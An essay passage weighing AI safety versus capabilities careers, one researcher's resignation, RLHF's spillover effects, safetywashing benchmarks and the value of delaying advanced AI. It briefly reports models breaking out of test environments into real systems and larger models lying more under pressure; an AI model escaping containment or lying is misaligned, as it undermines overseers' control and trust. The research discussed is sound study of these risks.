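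The passages Ellen quotes from his article say that people in high-performing teams learn a lot and gain a credential and useful connections. They also say that a "leading — but careful" AI project could do great good, and urge readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen doubted that most people who clicked on a job had read any of this, and suggested putting a link to the advice on reducing harm just above the button. That would take 80,000 Hours almost no effort, and it seems right even if 80,000 Hours is correct about the jobs.

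In the ratio model, the direct harm from a job taken for training is small compared with the harm from starting safety work later. Replaceability makes it smaller still. If the runner-up would be 95% as productive, refusing the job prevents only a twentieth of the direct harm. But if a company hires only people who can already do excellent research, they may not learn much there that they couldn't learn in a safety job.

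Unlike skill, influence counts only if the person hired would use it differently from the runner-up. Most new employees have no say over what a company trains or when, so they would have to stay long enough to gain authority without coming to think like everyone else. The commenter who answered Ellen still thought capabilities jobs at major AI companies were probably a net good. Capabilities staff may see work that the safety team doesn't, and colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's fears as part of the job more easily than an engineer's.

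An engineer can also use that credibility by leaving. In the same discussion, Ellen asked why nobody had yet blown the whistle on an AI company. The commenter replied that the danger wasn't real yet, and that people would give up their jobs once it was. Ellen didn't want to wait until then, and hoped for specific disclosures that lawyers and regulators could use, such as which copyrighted books a company had trained on.

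### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

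In that reasoning, the company thinks a less careful rival would take its place, and the employee thinks another employee would take theirs. In an interview carried by The Bhutanese, Coxon said that many of his colleagues agreed the industry's course was risky. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Each of them may be right that quitting alone would change little, but that doesn't show that the company could replace them all.

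Anthropic probably lost little research when Coxon left, because he had been there only four months (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). So the value of his resignation depends almost entirely on its effect on other people.

He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. A warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money, and Coxon told Axios he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but his post attacked OpenAI as well. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

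Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon proposed no legislation and gave no detailed account of how Anthropic develops its models. It quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected terrible policy to result. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would cut corners later under pressure. He may therefore have had no particular misdeed to report. That makes his resignation much weaker evidence than the disclosures Ellen had hoped for, and it gives a regulator little to act on.

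The clearest effect was that people still at the company spoke up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Both were responding to Coxon, so it is reasonable to credit him with prompting them to write when they did, though not with changing their beliefs.

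Their replies also strengthen the case for some worried people to stay at AI companies. Coxon drew attention by leaving, but readers could take the claim more seriously because Hubinger, who is responsible for alignment research, confirmed it. If everyone who shared his view had already left, nobody in his job could have confirmed it.

Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 got about a million in 48 hours. Coxon was the only one of the three who had worked mainly on capabilities, which fits the commenter's theory that an engineer's worry is harder to dismiss. But three cases are too few to test that theory,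 and much else had changed.

By September, polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov had found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Chance may decide which post starts one. If so, the next researcher to resign could write much the same thing and reach almost nobody.

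Politicians responded quickly. Within about 48 hours Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Coxon's letter had also brought three senators together on one bill, though it may not have been the cause.

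The record from Washington doesn't support this. On 10 September, two days after the post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. They had presumably started work on it before Coxon resigned. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

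Other events that might look like results of the resignation had begun earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly supported slowing down two days before Coxon posted, and in July more than a thousand AI employees had signed a letter about pacing. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" (ARI, 2026). Coxon may have helped their case, but the letter doesn't single him out.

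Later that month the United States and China began a dialogue on AI, and by mid-October six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Both came after the resignation, but that isn't evidence that he caused either.

Comparisons like Lichtenberg's include only resignations that people noticed, and the typical departure probably gets far less attention than even Sharma's. Following Coxon is therefore a poor bet for a safety researcher who is hard to replace, unless they have something specific to disclose. A capabilities researcher who was going to leave anyway loses very little by explaining why in public.

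### Refusing together

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". Such a call carries more weight when many people make it together. In 2024, Ellen similarly suggested that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending jobs at AI companies, a whole community might start trying to restrict the companies' work.

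In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred look to organised labour, meaning workers in general whose jobs AI takes or threatens, as a way to win a lasting international ban on frontier AI research. They start from a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to use AI accidents to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can explain away a small accident as a fixable fault, that a large one may come too late, and that a dangerous system may give no warning. Letting accidents happen to frighten the public is also hard to justify morally.

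They argue that mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. Unions already exist in many countries and could press several governments at once, with support from small businesses that AI threatens. But this works only if jobs disappear quickly. If jobs disappear slowly, governments can make small concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not retraining.

Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that, in the short run, campaigners might have to oppose measures that ease the effects of automation on workers, or even support faster automation, so that workers become angry enough to act. They admit that this is ethically dubious and that unemployment could instead bring authoritarian governments to power or add to the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan might also be self-defeating if the public learned that some of the people offering to defend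 workers had helped to put them out of work. That seems a serious weakness, because the strategy depends on workers' trust.

Another objection is that dangerous models could arrive before the job losses do. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors won't keep paying for larger models unless companies sell products along the way, so automation should come first. This is plausible if investors want early returns, but much less so if they will fund years of losses in the hope of much larger returns later.

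They don't discuss AI researchers refusing to work, but organising would increase the effect of researchers quitting too. Suppose 300 of a company's researchers, each producing 100 units a year, quit together. The company finds 60 replacements who produce 95 units each and 100 who produce 60, and leaves 140 posts empty. It loses 18,300 units a year, or 61 per person who left, compared with 5 when one person leaves alone. A credible threat to walk out might win concessions without anyone leaving.

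Such a threat is hard to make credible. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a salary and unvested shares, so the number of people who sign is a poor guide to how many would walk out. If staff at only one company refused, its rivals would carry on, and some of the strikers might join them. The company could also hand more of the work to AI agents, as Anthropic is already doing, and the more work the agents do, the less a walkout would hurt the company.

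## When safety research speeds up AI and when capabilities research makes it safer

Refusing capabilities work, alone or with colleagues, only makes sense for people who can tell it apart from safety research, and choosing between the two careers depends on the same distinction. But either kind of research can have an unintended effect on the other, called a spillover.

### How much spillover a safety project can afford

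Suppose each unit of safety work in a project also adds σ units of capabilities work. If the outcome depends on the logarithm of s/c, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers, one more person on the project changes that logarithm by about

1/s − σ/c

The project's net benefit is positive when σ is less than c/s, which is 50 in the earlier example of 600 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers. At σ = 5, the spillover cancels only a tenth of the benefit, but if safety is hard enough to lower the break-even point to 5, it cancels all of it.

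A typical safety researcher surely doesn't speed up capabilities as much as 50 people working on them full time, but one whose technique the whole industry adopts might. Suppose ten people spend a year on a method that makes each of the 30,000 capabilities researchers 2% more productive for a year. That adds 600 researcher-years of capabilities work (a researcher-year is one person's full-time research for one year). If the safety gain is only the ten researcher-years they put in, σ is 60 and the project does net harm. If the other 590 safety researchers each have a σ of 0.5, the average for the whole field is still only about 1.5. We therefore can't infer much about the most influential techniques from a low average.

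The same condition is easier to use when stated in weeks. To break even, the ten people's method would have to add 2% to the safety field's yearly output as well, which is 12 researcher-years, or about a week of the field's work. Whatever the sizes of the two fields, a project helps if it brings safety research forward by more weeks than it brings capabilities forward.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

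The best-known disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function scores the result, and the program adjusts itself to score higher. A reward function is easy to write for a game with points but hard to write for a task such as scrambling an egg. If it is badly written, the program can score well without doing what people wanted.

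Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward function from people instead. They showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a program playing a video game, and asked which clip was better. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. If it gives two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

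exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

so a clip that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The robot then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. With about an hour of human comparisons it learned to do a backflip.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites worries about misaligned AI as a reason for the work. The work was also meant from the start to make AI more useful, since the paper says that handling vaguely defined goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

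OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that continued text plausibly but often ignored what users asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to thousands of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of another set of prompts. The contractors rank the answers, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings.
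3. The language model writes more answers and adjusts itself to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The result was InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from its smallest version, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. For the largest version, the third step took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

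InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it also followed bad instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. OpenAI was selling these models, but the finding is still good evidence that a safety technique can make a model much more useful.

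### Whether it hastened commercial chatbots

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. That month Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on the method at OpenAI. He thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. His wild guess was that his work there on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He was judging his own career, though he also guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI.

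One critic commenting on the post thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and had thereby advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. He expected a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

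The evidence on this point is thin. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on its most highly rated answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, but other commenters said the two might also differ in their training data. The critic's best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. Another commenter attributed those replies to poor training.

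OpenAI's experiment gives Christiano some support. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. In log-odds, the scale that reward models use, the prompt closed about half the gap. The experiment compares GPT-3 with a model that went through all three training steps, so some of the remaining gap may come from imitation.

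Christiano and the critic moved closer to agreement as they argued. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks.

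Whether RLHF brought safety research forward by as much depends on how large the field is when the time is lost. McAleese counted 300 safety researchers in 2022, so four to eight weeks of the field's work was about 23 to 46 researcher-years. A method that halved the rate of made-up answers could plausibly be worth that. But if advanced AI arrives early, safety researchers lose the last weeks before it arrives, when the field may be much larger. With 3,000 researchers, the loss would be 230 to 460 researcher-years, or only about 25 if Christiano's figure of a few days is right.

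Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the good ones. Both points are right, but developing a method sooner also brings its commercial effects sooner.

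Christiano thought the benefit of developing RLHF was mostly a head start on harder problems. Researchers had to get basic human feedback working before they could try ideas such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. He admitted that most of this follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3, and that it needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of the RLHF work.

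Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly, so the delay would have gained less time than it seemed to. If he is right, fewer weeks were lost than either side estimated. RLHF probably did more good than harm on Christiano's figures, but on the critic's, a head start on a method that others would have found seems unlikely to be worth several hundred researcher-years.

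Safety work can also do harm by making a company willing to release a system. Suppose a fix halves the chance that a system causes a disaster once released, from 2% to 1%, but raises the chance of release from 30% to 90%. The overall risk rises from 0.6% to 0.9%. Such an increase is most likely when the fix removes the failures that customers notice and leaves the rare, catastrophic ones in place.

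### Publishing work on interpretability

Interpretability research can show people how to improve a model as well as how to check it. Suppose a team discovers why a model loses track of long arguments. Safety researchers could use the finding to follow the model's reasoning, and capabilities researchers could use it to build a model that reasons for longer. Publishing the finding helps safety relative to capabilities if it saves the average safety researcher more time than it saves the average capabilities researcher.

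A team that isn't sure whether to publish a finding can share it with a few safety groups first. If anyone building AGI would have to discover the same thing, the team can wait until someone else publishes it and then build on it openly. But secrecy means fewer people can check the work, and another safety group may be stuck without the result. It seems better to decide case by case than to publish everything or nothing. A reliable lie detector should probably be public, while a finding whose main use is to train larger models more cheaply probably shouldn't.

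### Safety tests that measure capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tried to measure how far safety tests differ from ordinary tests of ability. They gave 26 chat models 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by this score and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers called anything below 40% low.

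| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Treating groups of people equally | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
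| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Around half of the tests tracked capability closely. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Whether a test tracked capability could depend on the metric. They tried two measures of calibration, meaning whether a model is, for example, right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy and had a 95.5% correlation with capability. The other measures only the error in the model's confidence and had a 20% correlation.

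These correlations don't measure σ. Taller children read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, a high correlation doesn't show that work on a problem makes models more capable. It does suggest that larger models will do better on the problem without any special effort, which is a good reason to work on something else. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test measures anything important.

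Later tests have separated some safety properties from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes lying under pressure from simply being wrong. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). *PropensityBench* (2025) tests models' inclination to do dangerous things when they act as agents. Safe behaviour had a correlation of only about 10% with a popular rating of general ability.

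Studies from 2026 support the general worry but make single figures harder to trust. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse too much, were exceptions. A test's scoring method was a better predictor than its subject of which other tests it agreed with.

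Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests of AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Scores on that metric had a 76% correlation with scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had only a 16% correlation with them. This second correlation had been 85% in the first nine models they tried.

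*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) adds that scores on five safety tests depend on how the testers run them. *Safetywashing*'s "around half" is therefore best read as describing one set of tests and models in 2024. One correlation from a handful of models is too little evidence to judge a new project by.

### Capabilities research that may help safety

The 2022 post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* made the case that capabilities research can also help safety research. Its writer had given up working on AI strategy because every conclusion depended on what advanced AI would turn out to be like. Safety researchers couldn't experiment on language models until somebody had built them. Once InstructGPT existed, people noticed that it bluffed like a student who doesn't know the subject of an exam question,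 which gave researchers an early example of something like deception.

One commenter replied that most capabilities work doesn't try to understand how the systems work. The commenter compared it to engineers finding that a new engine runs surprisingly well, which teaches them little, when they would learn far more by filling the engine with sensors. The writer answered that someone has to build the engine first. Both are right, but the writer's point only justifies building a model worth studying, which researchers must then study to understand.

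A larger problem is that capabilities research shortens the time left for alignment research. Another commenter compared it to putting every alignment researcher to sleep for some years. The main question is whether earlier progress gives people more time with the relevant kind of AI or only leaves them less time overall.

A third commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. In one future, AGI is ten years away, and researchers have the kind of system that will become AGI for only the last two years. In the other, AGI is six years away, and researchers have that kind of system throughout. If a year of safety research with such a system is worth m years without one, the first future gives 8 + 2m units of safety research and the second gives 6m, so the shorter future is better if m is more than 2.

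That could easily be true, but the second future brings the new kind of system forward by eight years and AGI by only four. If research brings both forward by four years, safety researchers get 4 + 2m units instead of 8 + 2m, so they lose out however large m is. The writer's argument was therefore stronger before large language models existed. If AGI will come from something like today's models, researchers already have the relevant systems, and faster progress mostly leaves them less time. Whether alignment research would stall without new models matters more to the case for a halt than to one person's choice of career.

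Commercial demand can also lead capabilities researchers to do safety work. The writer pointed out that a company selling a question-answering system wants customers to trust the answers, so it has its own reason to stop the system from bluffing. This works best for failures that customers can see, since they won't complain about a deception they haven't noticed. The finding that larger models became more accurate and less honest suggests that demand for better answers isn't enough to make models honest.

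### Advancing a safer kind of AI

Some people think that one route to advanced AI is safer than the others, and that worried researchers should help it get there first. This is a form of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the speed of all technology. The argument is the only one here that favours capabilities research for its own sake.

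*When capabilities work is the safe bet* gives an example in which the first superintelligence could be based on either large language models (LLMs) or some other design. A "super genius" can make any one thing 10% more or less likely. Safety work on LLMs lowers the chance of doom by 1 percentage point, capabilities work on LLMs by almost 3 points more, and safety work on the other design by 1 point more again.

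These results fit a 50% chance that LLMs get there first, a 20% chance of doom if they do, and a 95% chance if they don't. The total risk of doom is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 57.5%.

| What the researcher does | Probability changed | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes LLMs safer | Doom with LLMs: 20% to 18% | 56.5% | 1 point |
| Helps LLMs get there first | LLMs first: 50% to 55% | 53.75% | 3.75 points |
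| Makes the other design safer | Doom with the other design: 95% to 85.5% | 52.75% | 4.75 points |

Even here, the best choice is safety research on the more dangerous design. Capabilities work on LLMs comes second only because the other design is so much more dangerous. If the chance of doom with the other design were 40%, advancing LLMs would reduce the risk by 1 point, as much as making them safer would. If the two designs were equally dangerous, advancing LLMs would not reduce the risk at all. Nobody has measured these three probabilities, and people who study the question disagree widely about them.

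As the post's writer says, the 10% shift is just as arbitrary, because so many people are already trying to advance LLMs that doing so might be much harder than the other two tasks. Suppose 50 people work on LLM capabilities for each person working on LLM safety, and one person's influence is inversely proportional to the size of the field. Then a researcher who could lower the risk by 1 point through safety work would lower it by only 0.075 points through capabilities work.

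The 10% rule also gives strange results when LLMs are already well ahead. If their chance of getting there first were 90%, the rule would raise it to 99% and cut the risk by 6.75 percentage points, even though LLMs need the least help when they are that far ahead.

The example also ignores that advancing LLMs could bring superintelligence sooner, leaving safety researchers less time to prepare. In the table's second option, the gain disappears if the lost time raises the chance of doom with LLMs from 20% to about 27%.

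The argument would work better for a neglected design if researchers had good evidence that it was safer, since a few people could make a real difference to its chances. It is a weak reason to join a company that already trains the largest language models.

### A test for classifying a project

A project's label and its team's name are poor guides to whether it speeds up AI, makes it safer or both. The following steps give a rough answer.

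1. Compare a couple of dozen existing models on the problem, using more than one metric. If the more capable ones already do much better, larger models may solve it without the project.
2. Apply the method to one model, keeping the computing power the same, and measure both the safety problem and the model's ordinary usefulness.
3. Estimate how many weeks the result would bring safety research forward, and how many weeks it would bring capabilities forward. Include the effect of any investment it attracts, and leave out whatever others would have done just as soon.
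4. If safety gains clearly more weeks, treat the project as safety research. If capabilities gain more, treat it as capabilities research. If the two estimates overlap, find out whether sharing the work less widely would settle the matter.

Making a chatbot more popular with the people who vote on its answers is capabilities research by this test, even if an alignment team does it, because larger models win more votes anyway and the main gain is a better product. A better way to catch models lying under pressure is safety research, because larger models don't seem to lie less and the method would do little to make them more capable. For RLHF as it stood in 2017, the third step gives an estimate of a few days to two months or more for capabilities, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for safety.

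## Directing research or delaying it: a comparison in researcher-years

If we measure a project by how many weeks it brings each field forward, we assume that safety depends on which research finishes first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this view of dangerous technologies in general in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he introduced the idea of differential technological development. His version included slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones.

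Bostrom thought a ban probably couldn't stop people developing a feasible and potentially very profitable technology, at least if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. A ban that some people break may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore wanted defences against nanobots to exist before many countries could build nanobots, and he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

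In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) thought Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. He pointed out that most people are better off with a lock, even though it won't keep out a determined burglar. Bostrom's exception for large factories also applies to frontier AI, which needs advanced chips. According to Nielsen, the company ASML has a near-monopoly on the technology for printing them.

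### Changing the order of arrival

Suppose a dangerous technology is 10 years away and the defence against it is 12 years away, so the world will be exposed for two years.

| Policy | Danger arrives in | Defence arrives in | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 years | 12 years | 2 |
| Halve the speed of all research | 20 years | 24 years | 4 |
| Double the speed of all research | 5 years | 6 years | 1 |
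| Bring the defence forward by three years | 10 years | 9 years | 0 |
| Halt work on the danger until the defence exists | More than 12 years | 12 years | 0 |

General caution, in the second row, postpones the danger but doubles the exposure, while going faster halves the exposure. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2002 for wanting superintelligence early. He expected it to speed up nanotechnology so much that the gap between the arrival of dangerous nanobots and the arrival of adequate defences would shrink. He thought people would have to face superintelligence's own dangers sooner or later anyway. Nielsen objected that the gap might not shrink if superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders.

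A halt to frontier training that lets safety research continue is an extreme form of differential development. If the halt stopped safety research too, both fields would later resume where they left off. Bostrom also saw steering and prohibition as compatible. In the same paper he argued that if a technology like nanobots was about to spread without any defence, countries should restrict its use, by force if persuasion failed, until a defence existed.

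*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gave a clearer account of what makes a technology protective, based on how technologies interact. It argues that a technology is worth advancing early if it reduces the risk from another one, as low-emission energy does by replacing fossil fuels. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. In AI, a safety technology would be a training method that stops a model from lying, a defensive technology would be software that repairs security holes before AI agents can exploit them, and a substitute for a general agent that does biology might be a program that only predicts protein shapes.

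Directing or delaying research works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. Nielsen doubts that people can agree on the effects. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, for example, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. This is a bigger problem for directing research than for delaying it, because a funder who picks the wrong "defence" may add to the danger, while someone who wants to delay a technology only has to be right that it is dangerous.

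### If the technology will come anyway

A common objection is that slowing a technology is pointless because somebody will develop it eventually. Bostrom discussed this in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the forum post *Differential technological development* collects the relevant passages. His technological completion conjecture is that unless research and development effectively stop, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. He had proposed it earlier in *The Future of Humanity* (2009).

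Bostrom argued that even if the conjecture is true, it still matters when people develop a technology, who develops it and in what context. He also noted that scientists who call funding cuts futile, because researchers abroad would do the work anyway, almost never call funding increases futile for the same reason. One explanation is self-interest. Another is that a technology may bring a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to everyone. If the harm will happen anyway, that country might as well take the benefit. Coxon described AI researchers reasoning similarly about their competitors.

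The conjecture has no deadline, so it is hard to see what evidence could refute it. A technology that nobody has built after 300 years could still be built later. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace uses penicillin to show how long a valuable technology can go undeveloped. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace suspects that people worried about AI treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless.

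### What one person's choice is worth

Steering and delay can both increase the researcher-years spent on safety before dangerous AI arrives. If s people work on safety and T years remain, the total is sT researcher-years, and a new safety researcher adds T.

Suppose that c people drive capabilities, that progress is proportional to their number, and that dangerous AI is T years away at the current pace. If one person leaves, the others need cT/(c − 1) years to finish the remaining cT researcher-years of work, or about T/c years longer. In that extra time, the s people in the safety field do sT/c researcher-years of work. Joining the safety field adds T researcher-years, which is c/s times as much.

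The table uses 600 safety researchers, 30,000 capabilities researchers and two remaining years.

| Choice | Delay to dangerous AI | Safety researcher-years added |
|---|---|---|
| Leave capabilities for work outside AI | 35 minutes | 0.04 |
| Join safety from outside AI | None | 2 |
| Move from capabilities to safety | 35 minutes | 2.04 |

The 0.04 researcher-years is about two weeks of one person's work. Joining safety research is worth 50 times as much, the same factor as in the ratio model. This calculation assumes only that safety work has to happen before a deadline that capabilities researchers set, not that the balance between the fields decides the outcome. An engineer who leaves an AI company out of worry about AI and goes into banking does about a fiftieth as much good as they would by moving to safety research, if they would be equally skilled at it.

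### The same sum for a campaign

If a campaign delays dangerous AI by a month, 600 safety researchers get 50 more researcher-years, as much as 25 new researchers would add over two years. Someone who campaigns for two years instead of doing safety research gives up 2 researcher-years, so to break even they have to delay dangerous AI by an average of 2/600 of a year, or about 1.2 days. A hundred such people would together have to delay it by an average of four months. If they had a 10% chance of success, they would need a delay of more than three years when they succeeded. Campaigners who couldn't have done safety research can break even with a shorter delay, since they give up only whatever else they would have done.

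Gaining 1.2 days by persuading individual capabilities researchers to leave AI would take 50 departures, even if their employers replaced nobody. Persuading one capabilities researcher to move to safety would do slightly more good than all 50 departures. A campaign for delay makes more sense when it aims at a decision that binds many people at once, such as a law or an agreement between companies.

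The commenter who dismissed campaigning in 2010 thought it both less useful than research and less likely to succeed. The calculation gives little support to the first claim, because even a short delay would be worth a lot. The case against campaigns has to rest on their chances of success, their cost and their side effects. They could provoke hostility from AI researchers and delay the benefits of AI. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. About five million people would die during a month's delay, and the researcher-year calculation doesn't count those deaths.

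The value of a pause depends on how much it delays dangerous AI, which may be much less than the length of the pause a company announces. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If this delayed dangerous AI by six weeks, the safety field would gain about 69 researcher-years. But the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, which would give the field 3 to 5 researcher-years. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and the announcement didn't stop its competitors.

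The project's Eli Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). In July, the project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the 12-year delay would give today's safety field 7,200 more researcher-years, six times the 1,200 it would complete in two years.

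### Delay is worth more to a larger field

A month's delay adds 5 researcher-years if the safety field has 60 people and 500 if it has 6,000. Delay adds time at the end, when a growing field is largest. If the safety field kept growing by McAleese's 21% a year, the delay from 2028 to 2040 would add about 41,000 researcher-years instead of 7,200. Such growth may not last 14 years, but a long delay would be worth far more if the field used it to recruit.

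In two years, 600 people do 1,200 researcher-years of work. Doubling either the number of people or the time adds another 1,200. Doubling both brings the total to 4,800, a gain of 3,600, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

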